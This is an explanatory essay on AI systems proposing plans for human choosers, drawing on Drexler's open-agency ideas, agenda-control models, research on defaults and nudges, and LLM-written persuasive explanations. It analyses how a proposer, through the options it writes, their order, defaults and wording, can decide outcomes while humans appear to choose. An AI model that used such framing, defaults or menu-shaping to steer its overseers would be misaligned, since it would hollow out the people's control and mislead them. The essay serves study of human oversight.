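# Choosing among AI-proposed plans: who sets the ends?

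## The proposal that machines plan and humans choose

One proposal for using very capable AI systems safely is to have them draw up plans and let people choose among them. Suppose a city council has 400 million euros to spend on transport over ten years. It asks an AI planner for four plans, reads the summaries, debates them and picks one. The council could also send the plans back with comments, or reject all four and keep the existing transport network. Here the AI system is the *proposer*, the council is the *chooser*, the four plans are the *menu*, and the existing network is the *status quo*. Human planning offices have long served councils in roughly this way. But an AI proposer may come to know far more about transport than anyone on the council, and may do nearly all of the thinking before the vote.

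The engineer Eric Drexler makes an influential case for this division of labour in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He holds that people can use AI competence "without ceding control", with the systems supplying the means to ends that people still choose.

### Ends, means and a planner with no ends of its own

An end is something a person wants for its own sake or, more loosely, the aim that a plan serves. A means is whatever helps achieve it. A tram line is a means to shorter journeys, which are themselves mostly a means to letting people reach jobs and spend evenings at home. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) call such a chain a goal hierarchy, in which lower-level goals serve higher ones.

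A planner can work out that the tram costs three times as much as bus lanes and carries twice as many people at rush hour. More calculation can't settle whether the city should pay for it, because that depends on a ranking of the things the city cares about. A system with no ends of its own has to get that ranking from outside.

In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler argues that intelligence and goals are separate dimensions that happen to occur together in animals, so a highly capable AI system need not have ends of its own. Lineages that failed to preserve themselves died out, which is why drives shape everything an organism does. Developers select AI systems for task performance, and the training objective does not include the system's own survival. He thinks the default result is "responsive agency", in which the system applies its intelligence when someone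 gives it a prompt or a role. He acknowledges that AI systems can pursue goals, since language models pick up goal-directed patterns from human writing and a careless design could make those patterns persistent.

People dispute this, but the difficulty with the arrangement remains even if Drexler is right, because a system without ends can still be biased. If a planner was trained on decades of road-engineering reports, or scores plans by minutes saved because minutes are easy to count, its plans will favour some residents over others, whether or not it has any goal of doing so.

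The planner is part of what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task for a client, including the task of developing new services. He proposes this as an alternative to the usual image of superintelligence as a single mind pursuing its goals in the world. In his standard example, a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry to turn one text into another, and then stop. Together the services could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, without any component pursuing a long-term plan for the world.

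Drexler treats planning as one service among others and sketches how it might work for engineering design. A conversational layer turns the client's words into a rough concept, and a second layer turns the concept into a technical specification. A search process then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs against the client's objectives and constraints, including constraints the client never stated.

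### Why leaders would keep the decision

Section 27 of Drexler's report responds to the objection that competition would end this arrangement, since those who let AI decide would beat those who wait for human decisions. Drexler concedes the point for tactical decisions such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where speed matters so much that people will put AI systems in direct control. But he argues that a strategic plan guides action over a long period, so its quality matters more than speed, and that the stakes are higher and the criteria less clear. A plan developed slowly can also provide for fast reactions. His example is US nuclear strategy, which took decades of planning and revision and still provides for an immediate counterstrike.

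The argument then depends on the claim that "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." As a claim about capability, this is hard to fault. A system that can find the best plan has, in effect, compared it with others, and it can present the best several with little extra work. A leader who asks for options instead of a decision gives up very little, and keeps some protection in case the system's ranking differs from the leader's own. Drexler expects leaders to recognize that, unless they are highly confident the system will choose as they would wish, each further decision they hand over adds risk and brings less benefit than the last.

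When the system does not know the leader's preferences, it is less clear what makes an option excellent. Drexler proposes Pareto criteria, under which one plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The planner can discard the dominated plans and leave the person to weigh the benefits, drawbacks and risks of the rest. Drexler adds that nobody need optimise the proposals to induce a particular choice. The Pareto rule is attractive because a planner can apply it without having ends. But hundreds of transport plans may remain when cost, speed, noise and access all matter, and something still has to pick the four that the council sees. The rule also compares plans only on the counts that somebody has decided to score.

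Drexler also writes that a leader short of time could skim the list, trusting that everything on it is good, and make "a quick, gut choice". This supports his point that human choice need not be slow, since a hasty choice does little harm if every option is excellent. But in that case the leader's judgement adds almost nothing to the quality of the result, and a random choice might do nearly as well. Section 27 makes a good case that leaders will keep the authority to choose, but it leaves open how much their choices will affect what happens.

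### Who does what in an open agency

By 2023 Drexler could point to large language models as a concrete candidate for the proposer. In an essay that year he described the "open agency model", in which generative models produce many different plans in response to a prompt, and most of the plans go unused. Separate critics compare and evaluate the plans. Task-focused agents carry out the selected plan in increments, with budgets and schedules, while other systems monitor the results and guide revisions. The prompt includes the goal, and perhaps a spending limit and a sketch of the kind of plan the client has in mind. Drexler thinks this makes goals easier to change, because an agent with a built-in goal may resist changes to it, whereas a planning model only needs a new prompt. His everyday example is travel planning, where a system suggests itineraries, the traveller picks one and the system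 makes the reservations. He argues that the same pattern scales up to consequential tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug.

In the 2023 essay, Drexler writes that critics "help select proposals" but does not specify who makes the final selection. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, he explicitly assigns the choice of plans to humans, whose AI advisers compete to identify problems and discuss options. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a more recent restatement, keeps that division and adds that assessment of the results should feed into revising "both means and ends". A council working this way would send its brief to several planning models, hear the critics, vote, and then monitor passenger figures. After three years, it might change the plan, and possibly the goal the plan was meant to serve.

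Drexler's model specifies roles but leaves open which systems fill them. To prevent a misunderstanding, he notes that a single large AI model could in principle write the plans, criticise them and advise the council on which to take. He relies on diverse systems with opposed roles to keep the components from colluding, but whoever sets up the agency has to supply that diversity.

A commenter on *the open agency model* raised a different difficulty, that giving a system its goals as prompts does not guarantee that the whole system will be easy to redirect. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The commenter wanted to see concrete architectures analysed for how easily they can be redirected. This seems right, since a city that has signed ten years of contracts because of one prompt would still be bound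 by them after changing the prompt.

How much Drexler is claiming is open to interpretation. In a reader's guide called *how and why to read drexler on ai*, Owen Cotton-Barratt takes the work as a map of what people could build, meant to help them choose better among the possibilities. He sees it as neither a straight prediction nor quite a prescription. On this reading, the question about the arrangement is what it would preserve if a government adopted it.

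Something close to this division of labor already exists in AI research. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model of that name, includes a study of how the model's developers worked with AI agents, based on 769 task records from 56 participants and the agents' logs. Agents frequently proposed the methods and carried out the revisions, while humans kept most of the final decisions. This finding shows who made the decisions but not how they made them. The result could come from a team that weighed every proposal against its own aims or from one that approved whatever came up first.

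### The worry and two ways to measure it

The worry is that people formally make the decision, but the machine proposing the plans determines what that decision achieves. This can happen even when the machine isn't hostile and none of the plans has a hidden danger. For example, a council might have to choose among four competent, honestly described transport plans, none of which does much for what the council cares about.

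Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. By that definition, a council that votes freely but never sees a plan suited to its aim has lost some control, even though nobody has taken it.

Work on human oversight raises a similar concern. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) distinguishes the power to define goals from final authority over choices, and requires that human choices actually shape the outcome. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) holds that only the human principal should set policy goals, with AI advising, and accepts a sign-off as a safeguard only if the signer has real control. Drexler also warns, in *The Resource Frame*, that systems selected for pleasing people put human agency, judgement and values at risk.

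Judging whether choices "truly shape" an outcome requires asking how the outcome would have differed in two cases. *Sensitivity to the chooser* is how much the outcome would differ if the chooser had wanted something else and the proposer's leaning had stayed the same. *Sensitivity to the proposer* is how much it would differ if the proposer had leaned another way and the chooser's wants had stayed the same. If O(w, l) is the outcome when the chooser wants w and the proposer leans l, the first sensitivity is the distance from O(w, l) to O(w′, l), and the second is the distance from O(w, l) to O(w, l′).

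The council's choices can be illustrated with invented figures. In each case, the council wants either faster commutes or better access for residents without cars, and the planner leans towards either roads or public transport. The brief is always "improve transport within the budget". The planner offers four plans, and the council picks the one that does most for what it wants. The table gives the chosen plan, the cut in the average commute, and the number of residents without cars who gain a reasonable journey to work or hospital.

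| | Planner leans towards roads | Planner leans towards public transport |
|---|---|---|
| **Council wants faster commutes** | Wider ring road: 6 minutes, 2,000 people | Suburban rail: 5 minutes, 25,000 people |
| **Council wants access for people without cars** | Motorway express bus: 3 minutes, 8,000 people | Orbital bus network: 2 minutes, 45,000 people |

The council that wants access and has the road-leaning planner gets the express bus, which helps 8,000 people. If it had wanted faster commutes, its chosen plan would have helped 2,000, so the sensitivity to the chooser is 6,000 people. If the planner had leaned towards public transport, the chosen plan would have helped 45,000, so the sensitivity to the proposer is 37,000, about six times as large. The order reverses for commute times, where changing what the council wants moves the average by three minutes and changing the planner's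 lean moves it by one. The council does influence the outcome, but it mostly influences commute times, which it cares about less than access. An observer at the meeting would see a free vote in which the council took the plan that suited it best.

The two sensitivities can both be high or both be low. Both are low, for example, when a river and a steep hill leave only one affordable route. Sensitivity to the chooser can also be near zero because the chooser is *rubber-stamping*, or approving almost anything proposed. Dependence on the proposer can be good, as when the council replaces a poor planner with a good one and the outcome improves. The comparison therefore has to hold the planners' competence fixed and vary only their lean, which is hard to do in practice.

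The bland brief also makes the arrangement look worse than it has to be. Suppose the council had asked for plans that get people without cars to work and to hospital. A planner that followed this brief faithfully would have offered the orbital buses whatever its lean, so the outcome would be more sensitive to the chooser and less sensitive to the proposer. This is probably the main advantage of letting goals enter as prompts. But the council would have to know what it wants before seeing any plans, and many people find out what they want by comparing plans. The layers of Drexler's design service between the brief and the menu can also reintroduce a lean when they turn loose words into a specification and fill in what the client left unsaid.

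Nobody can observe either quantity directly, because the city builds only one network. But the council can easily make rough estimates. It can give the same planner a brief with different priorities, give its real brief to a planner with a different background, and note which plan it would pick each time.

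## How whoever writes the options limits the outcome

### Counting the selection in bits

A council that picks one of four transport plans does only a small part of the selecting. In information theory, a bit is the amount of selection needed to halve a set of possibilities. Going from four plans to one takes two halvings, so the council supplies 2 bits. Suppose the budget would allow a million different plans, a modest number given that routes, stops, fares and timetables can all vary. Narrowing those to four takes about 18 bits (log₂ 250,000). By this measure, whoever wrote the four options did about nine-tenths of the selecting before the council met.

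That figure can mislead, because it reflects only the number of options and not how much they differ. Most of the million plans are obviously bad, like a tram that misses the railway station, and any competent planner would reject them whatever its lean. Many others are nearly identical, differing only in the position of one bus stop. The council's choice, though only 2 bits, might settle whether the city gets a ring road or a railway. A better measure would count only the rejected plans on which planners with different leans would disagree, but that is much harder to calculate.

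The council also narrows the options before the vote, through its brief. If the brief rules out all but 1,000 of the million plans, it supplies about 10 bits and the proposer only 8. Asking for more menus under the same brief adds relatively little, because each doubling of the number of plans adds only one bit. A council that calls for ten menus and picks from all forty plans supplies 5.3 bits instead of 2. Changing the brief can add far more, if the council can work out from the plans it dislikes what it should have asked for.

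### An offer that is only just acceptable

Counting bits also leaves out the proposer's aim. The standard model of a proposer with an aim comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In this model, only one official, such as a school superintendent, can put a budget to the voters, who can approve it or fall back on a status quo fixed by law. Economists had often assumed instead that competition for votes leads candidates to offer what the median voter wants.

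In a version with one chooser, the possible budgets run from 0 to 100. The chooser's ideal is 50, and a budget is worse for the chooser the further it is from 50 in either direction. The status quo is 20, so the chooser will accept anything up to 80, which is equally far from 50. The proposer's ideal is 90, so it offers 80. The chooser is indifferent between 80 and the status quo, and accepts. (Romer and Rosenthal also assume that indifferent voters approve.) The chooser voted freely and knew exactly what was on offer, but ended up no better off than before.

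The result depends heavily on the status quo:

| Status quo | Offers the chooser accepts | Proposer's offer | Distance from the chooser's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 40 |

When the fallback is tolerable, the chooser can refuse without losing much, so the proposer has to come close to what the chooser wants. The proposer gets its own ideal if the fallback is 0. Romer and Rosenthal prove for majority votes that lowering a status quo already below the median voter's ideal never lowers the budget the official can get approved, and may raise it. They conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, a result they call "seemingly perverse". If every tax needs approval, a refusal means no schools at all, and the official can exploit that threat. They suggested testing the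 model in Oregon, where the state calculated each school district's fallback budget from a base tied to its spending in 1916, raised by 6 per cent a year. The fallback therefore varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current spending.

The outcome in this model is very sensitive to small changes in what the chooser wants. With the status quo at 20, if the chooser's ideal drops from 50 to 40, the highest acceptable offer drops from 80 to 60, so the outcome moves twice as far as the ideal. If the proposer's ideal rises from 90 to 100, nothing changes. But the chooser's preferences only limit what the proposer can get, and a proposer whose ideal was 50 would have offered 50. Testing only the first two changes could therefore give the false impression that the chooser was in charge. To estimate its planner's influence, a council has to compare planners with quite different preferences.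 It should also check how much better the chosen plan is than doing nothing.

The proposer in this model needs no bad motive, since Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent may sincerely believe that the community needs more schooling. The proposer arguably needs no motive at all, so the model could also apply to an AI planner. For example, a developer could build a planner that scores plans by minutes saved, discards those the council would probably reject, and proposes the highest scorer left. That planner solves the same problem as the superintendent, who maximises spending subject to approval.

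The model's other assumptions are more demanding. The proposer knows exactly what the chooser will accept, and there is only one vote. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) also considers uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. A proposer that is unsure of the limit has reason to be more generous, since an offer of 85 would fail and leave it with 20, though a planner that has read twenty years of council minutes may be fairly sure. The model also assumes that no one else can put an option forward, which Romer and Rosenthal call the crucial feature of the process. A longer menu from the same proposer need not help, since a council offered 80, 85, 90 and 95 still ends up with 80. Adding a single plan at 50, from any source, would end the proposer's control over the outcome.

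A chooser who can send proposals back might also hold out for something nearer 50, although each refusal means living with 20 for longer. Repetition can't make things worse for one person with settled preferences, because that person will only replace a plan with another that is at least as good, but it can make things worse for a group.

### Groups and the order of votes

Suppose three councillors are choosing between a tram, a bus network and a ring road. Ines prefers the tram, then the buses, then the road. Jonas prefers the buses, then the road, then the tram. Marta prefers the road, then the tram, then the buses. Ines and Marta give the tram a majority over the buses, Ines and Jonas give the buses a majority over the road, and Jonas and Marta give the road a majority over the tram. The majority's preferences are circular, although each councillor's ranking is consistent.

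If the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on the order. If the first vote is between the buses and the road, the buses win and then lose to the tram. If it is between the tram and the buses, the tram wins and then loses to the road. As long as councillors vote for what they prefer each time, the option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the result. Cycles like this, in which every option loses to another, can't arise when the only issue is how much to spend and each voter likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal. They can arise when plans differ in several ways at once, as transport plans do.

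Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied how an agenda affects a group's decision partly because they faced the problem themselves. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to decide which aircraft to keep in its fleet, and they had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. Earlier meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and the members, who held strong and conflicting opinions, were to choose among the rest by majority vote at one meeting. If the numbers were 300,000 and 300, the earlier meetings had done about 10 bits of selection and left about 8 for the final vote. Plott and Levine conclude that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They add that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

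Voters' foresight may not solve the problem. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person makes a series of proposals, fitting each to the status quo that earlier votes have left. Even though the voters look ahead and the proposer cannot commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. This requires a condition on preferences that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds in rich policy spaces, including problems of dividing up resources. A proposer who faces a group can win each vote with a different majority, so the good fallback that protected the single chooser gives the group no lasting protection. The result is theoretical and assumes that the proposer has sole control of the agenda, so a council whose members can propose amendments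 is in a better position. But it weakens the idea that a council is safe because it can always ask for another plan.

### What people leave off their own lists

The plans a proposer leaves out matter because people can't easily think of them on their own. The psychologist Charles Gettys ran a research programme on how people come up with options, which led to *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). The programme's final report, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983), states that participants typically produced two or three actions worth adopting when between 20 and 40 deserved consideration. They thought they had missed only 2.5 to 5 good ones. Substantial rewards for better lists made little difference. The pattern held across five studies, although these used only two problems.

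Study participants who received a specific action could rarely work out the strategy behind it and find other actions of the same kind, although those who received a general strategy could usually turn it into specific actions. A menu consists of specific examples, so a councillor who reads about a motorway express bus may never think of the general idea of buses that bypass the centre, or of the orbital network that the planner left out. Taking more time may not help, since participants who returned to a problem after a week mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas.

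People may also be too confident in lists that come from someone else. In a related experiment, participants overrated sets of possible explanations for some data, whether they had written the sets themselves or the experimenter had supplied them. If that carries over from explanations to plans, a council will tend to assume that four plans include all the options worth considering.

Some people do much better. Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good students. The students averaged 26 distinct actions, about twice as many as participants in an earlier study of a different problem, and nine of the 12 had an idea in every broad category. The graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem outside their expertise, which suggests general inventiveness mattered more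 than knowledge of the subject. Even so, the average student found only about a seventh of the 180 distinct actions on the 12 lists combined. Pooling lists helps, but discussion seems to waste much of the benefit. Gettys found that small groups did far better when members worked separately and combined their lists than when they talked the problem through.

The brief is likely to have gaps too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied how well people can list their own objectives, and how important they consider the ones they overlook but later accept as relevant. A council that forgets to mention hospital journeys may get four plans that ignore them, with nothing in the plans to remind it.

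### What language models choose for people

A language model might fill these gaps, or it might have gaps of its own. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from studies in which OpenAI models made everyday choices for people. In the first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for each of 1,000 American users, using only pages the user already followed. When it knew nothing about the user, it chose more popular pages than a random pick from each pair would have. When it had a profile of the user and ten other pages they followed, it favoured popular pages less but narrowed the range of topics more. These effects were all small, at most about a third of a standard deviation.

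The second study compared the models' choices with new human ones. It had 348 people each pick 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and AI agents then chose from the same catalogues. The generic agent's picks were much more popular than the person's own, by about 2.2 standard deviations, but slightly more varied. The personalised agent's picks were less popular than the person's own and, on one of two measures, less varied. So AI agents don't narrow choices in every respect, and personalisation changes which kind of variety people lose. The losses were larger when agents picked items one at a time instead of all at once.

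The most relevant result for a menu is that people with unusual tastes were mostly no more likely than others to get unusual selections from their personalised agents. The exception was agents given the person's earlier choices in the same field, such as past film picks. In the terms used for the council, most of the personalised agents had low sensitivity to the chooser on this point, even though each had a description of the person it was choosing for.

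When people chose for themselves, those who saw the catalogue sorted by ChatGPT made choices about as distinctive and varied as those who saw it in random order. But they could still choose from all 150 items, while the agents in the main comparison made the whole choice themselves. A menu of four, which Matz and colleagues didn't test, falls between these cases because the machine cuts the catalogue and the person picks from what is left. If the generic agent also favours popular options when it writes a menu, a city with unusual needs could lose a lot, while one with ordinary needs would lose little.

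### Machine-written plans in Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI proposers on something closer to strategic planning, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The software produced "courses of action", the military term for candidate plans. In the second experiment, the task was to match available aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools had produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle faults, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather.

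Henley's Air Force account of the same trial, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software as about as accurate as people. Both descriptions could be true if the human plans in that trial also had faults. In the third trial, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took around 19 minutes and only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best system reached 97 per cent. These percentages compare the best of several systems with typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, which featured in the general's example of a subtle error, so the organisers had to add its effects by hand.

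Even with those reservations, the trials are good evidence that a machine can quickly produce more workable options than a human team. But a high share of viable plans doesn't mean that the plans differ much from one another or include the one that best fits the commander's aims. In the second trial, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander in a hurry can't compare 300 plans, so a person or a program has to make a shortlist. Cutting 300 plans to three takes 6.6 bits of selection and choosing one of the three takes 1.6, so generating more plans gives the commander no more say if the software makes the shortlist.

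### When a proposer widens the menu

Still, people who write their own options also produce a short list, and Gettys's results suggest that it is often a poor one. Suppose the council's staff, working alone, would have proposed only a bus-lane scheme that gives 5,000 residents without cars a reasonable journey. The road-leaning planner in the earlier example offers an express bus that helps 8,000. Using the planner therefore helps 3,000 more people, but a planner that leaned towards public transport would have helped 37,000 more than that. Defenders of the arrangement can correctly cite the gain and critics the shortfall, because they are comparing the same plan with different alternatives.

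The outcome also depends on how people use the plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third DASH trial, described some of the AI output as "about 80% solutions" and said it gave the team a starting point. A team that reworks a proposal can end up with a plan that was not among the original options, which a vote among four finished plans does not allow. The findings on cues suggest that a team can also get more from a proposer by asking for general kinds of plan first and specific plans afterwards, because people are better at filling in a strategy than at noticing that one is missing.

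The gain is most secure when the AI's plans are added to options that people could already write themselves. The staff's bus-lane scheme is modest, but the council can fall back on it if it dislikes the AI's proposals. If the city closes its planning office because the AI is faster, the fallback becomes the existing network, and the AI's next proposal only has to improve on that. On the scale used earlier, this would be like moving the status quo from 40 to 20, which lets the proposer raise its offer from 60 to 80.

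## How wording, order and defaults steer a choice

Suppose the list of four transport plans is final. Someone still has to order the plans, write a paragraph about each, and decide what happens if the council does nothing. The planner might mark the express bus as "recommended", or whoever writes the agenda might schedule work on it to start in March unless the council votes for something else. Either makes the express bus the *default*. The plans and their consequences are the same in every version, so if the council's pick changes, the presentation must have changed it. Behavioural scientists call such a change in presentation a nudge if it forbids nothing and leaves the costs of the options roughly the same.

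### Why people keep the default

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were donors unless they declined, another that residents were not donors unless they agreed, and a third had to choose without a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that 82 per cent agreed to donate when donating was the default, 79 per cent when there was no default, and 42 per cent when not donating was the default. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so physical effort explains little of the 40-point gap.

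Johnson and Goldstein suggested that defaults work through effort, implied endorsement and loss. Keeping a default takes no effort, while changing it may require filling in a form, making a phone call or having unpleasant thoughts about death. People may also read the default as advice from whoever set it. And they may treat it as something they already have, so that giving it up feels like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

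A default can decide a vote. For example, a councillor scores the orbital buses' advantage in access as 10 and the ring road's advantage in speed as 7. Without a default, she picks the buses. If the road is the default, switching to the buses means gaining 10 and giving up 7. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (an illustrative figure), the 7 counts as 14 and she keeps the road. If the buses are the default, she keeps them. Had the buses' advantage been 20, she would have picked them whichever plan was the default. With losses counting double, the default decides the vote only when neither plan's advantage is more than twice the other's.

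Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, looked for evidence of all three mechanisms in 58 sets of results. Two trained coders rated how likely each study's design was to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where the design implied a recommendation or presented the default as the status quo. Ease made no clear difference, but the studies rarely varied how hard it was to switch. Governments sometimes change this. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

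Implied endorsement probably matters most with an AI planner, because the planner may know far more about transport than the council does. It makes sense to follow the planner's recommendation insofar as it reflects facts, such as a high risk that the tram will go over budget. But the recommendation also reflects some weighting of speed against access, and the planner has no special authority on that. The word "recommended" doesn't separate the facts from the weighting. Trust matters too. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite work by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

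### From the recorded choice to the result

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four countries where donors had to register, between 4 and 28 per cent of people counted as consenting, compared with about 86 per cent or more where people had to opt out. The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for factors such as religion and transplant facilities, they estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of 16 per cent. Families can object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to carry out transplants. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in health care infrastructure.

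Pensions show a similar pattern. In a study of new employees by Madrian and Shea (2001), 86 per cent joined the retirement plan when the employer enrolled them automatically and 50 per cent when they had to sign up, according to White. But some of those who didn't sign up at first would have joined later. In a chart from the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 55 per cent of workers who had to sign up themselves had joined by the second month and about 80 per cent by the twentieth.

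Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Smaller than We Thought?* that automatic enrolment raises saving by only 0.6 per cent of income in the long run. Employees often leave their firms, and many withdraw a large part of their savings when they do.

So a default can change what people sign much more than it changes what eventually happens to them. This is somewhat reassuring for the council, but only if it can change its decision later. An employee can change a pension contribution next month, but a city that has dug up its main street for a tram can't easily switch to buses.

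### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering about 74,000 participants, and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Defaults had a clearly positive effect in 46 sets and no clear effect in ten, while in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. They found no sign that journals had inflated the average by publishing only the successes, although their tests for this are unreliable when results vary so much.

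The effectiveness of nudges in general is more disputed. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects of nudges, including defaults, reminders and reworded information, and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many disappointing results went unpublished.

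| Type of nudge | Average before correction | Average after correction | Evidence on whether there is an average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information (such as wording and social comparison) | 0.25 | 0.00 | Strongly against |
| Assistance (such as reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | Moderately against |
| Structure (including defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | Undecided |
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | Undecided |

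When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study, the corrected average for structure nudges rose to 0.23, and the evidence leaned towards a real effect. They also found signs of real variation in all three categories, so some nudges may work well even where the average is near zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the correction, noting that 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half the effects must be negative, so the methods treat most of those as unpublished. But perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little and a few do a lot. The data fit either account. Counting only positive results, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 after correction, with a plausible range from 0.14 to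 0.60. Some nudges do succeed, but a planner can't tell from this average whether the next one will. The research blog Data Colada rejects both averages as meaningless because the pooled studies have so little in common.

*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies of nudges. The average effect was small before correction and indistinguishable from zero afterwards, and the reviewers found no reliable way to tell where nudges work.

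Government trials avoid much of the publication problem because the agencies record every trial, including the failures. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 trials from two US government "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication. They left out the one trial that changed a default, and according to their 2020 working version, institutional constraints largely prevent these units from changing defaults. The 1.4-point average therefore reflects nudges such as simpler letters and reminders. Most of those letters urged people to act, for example by renewing a savings plan, which is a different task from choosing among four plans that have already been proposed.

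The evidence suggests that defaults seriously influence choices, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. A change of wording should be expected to have little effect unless a test on similar people and choices shows otherwise.

### True sentences that change a choice

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested wording written by a language model. In the study, 529 people stated what they wanted in an instant coffee or a Vienna hotel, and a program found four matching items. Two had a green attribute, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. The model then wrote a two-sentence explanation for each item. Participants made a hypothetical choice and didn't see real brands, prices or ratings.

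When the model's explanations left out the green attribute, 51 per cent of people chose a green item, about what random choice would produce. When the explanations simply stated the attribute, the figure was 54 per cent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. It rose to 69 per cent when the model described a benefit, such as reducing landfill waste by buying the coffee, and to 67 per cent when the model wrote that other customers had widely chosen the item for its packaging. About 18 more people in every 100 chose a green item when the model described a benefit than when it left the attribute out. After adjusting for differences between participants, the odds of a green choice were 2.39 times as high.

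The researchers also measured how much each participant cared about protecting nature. Each extra point on that scale multiplied the odds of a green choice by 1.33, so describing the benefit raised the odds about as much as three extra points would. Both estimates are uncertain, so this is only a rough comparison of how much the choice depended on the proposer's description and how much it depended on the chooser's own values.

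The participants' reports gave little sign of the influence. Every group was equally satisfied with its choices, and people found choosing easier when the explanation described a benefit or mentioned other customers. The plain statement made people rate the explanations as more useful but hardly affected what they chose. A council that surveyed its members after a vote could learn that they liked the briefing, but not whether it had decided the result.

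The experiment does not isolate the effect of wording. Describing a benefit also gives people a reason to choose it, and someone who had never connected packaging with landfill may have learned something relevant. The claim about other customers goes further beyond rewording, because the researchers checked whether the claims about the green attribute were accurate, but not whether those customers had done what was claimed. All three groups that read about the attribute also saw a green badge, and in a pilot the text alone had much weaker effects.

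There is also reason to wait for a replication, because Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues report no average effect for green nudges after correcting for publication bias (*No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, 2026). But Halimeh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by El Majjodi and colleagues in which AI-written explanations influenced recipe choices as effectively as traffic-light labels. Some AI wording may well work in some settings even if green nudges have no effect on average.

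Halimeh and colleagues shuffled the four items for each participant so that position could not distort the comparison. Order should matter most to someone who reads down a list and stops at the first acceptable option, as Drexler's hurried leader might. If all four plans are acceptable, that person always takes the first, so whoever orders the list makes the choice. A patient reader with a short list is less likely to be swayed by the order. In the catalogue study by Matz and colleagues, sorting by ChatGPT barely affected how distinctive or varied people's choices were, though people could still have favoured items near the top.

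### What conversation adds

A chatbot can present the same options over several turns. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people work through classic decision problems with a chatbot. Some problems described the same facts in different ways. Others, such as dividing a budget, either presented the options neutrally or described one as the existing arrangement. Both the wording and the mention of an existing arrangement influenced people's choices, much as they do in written questionnaires.

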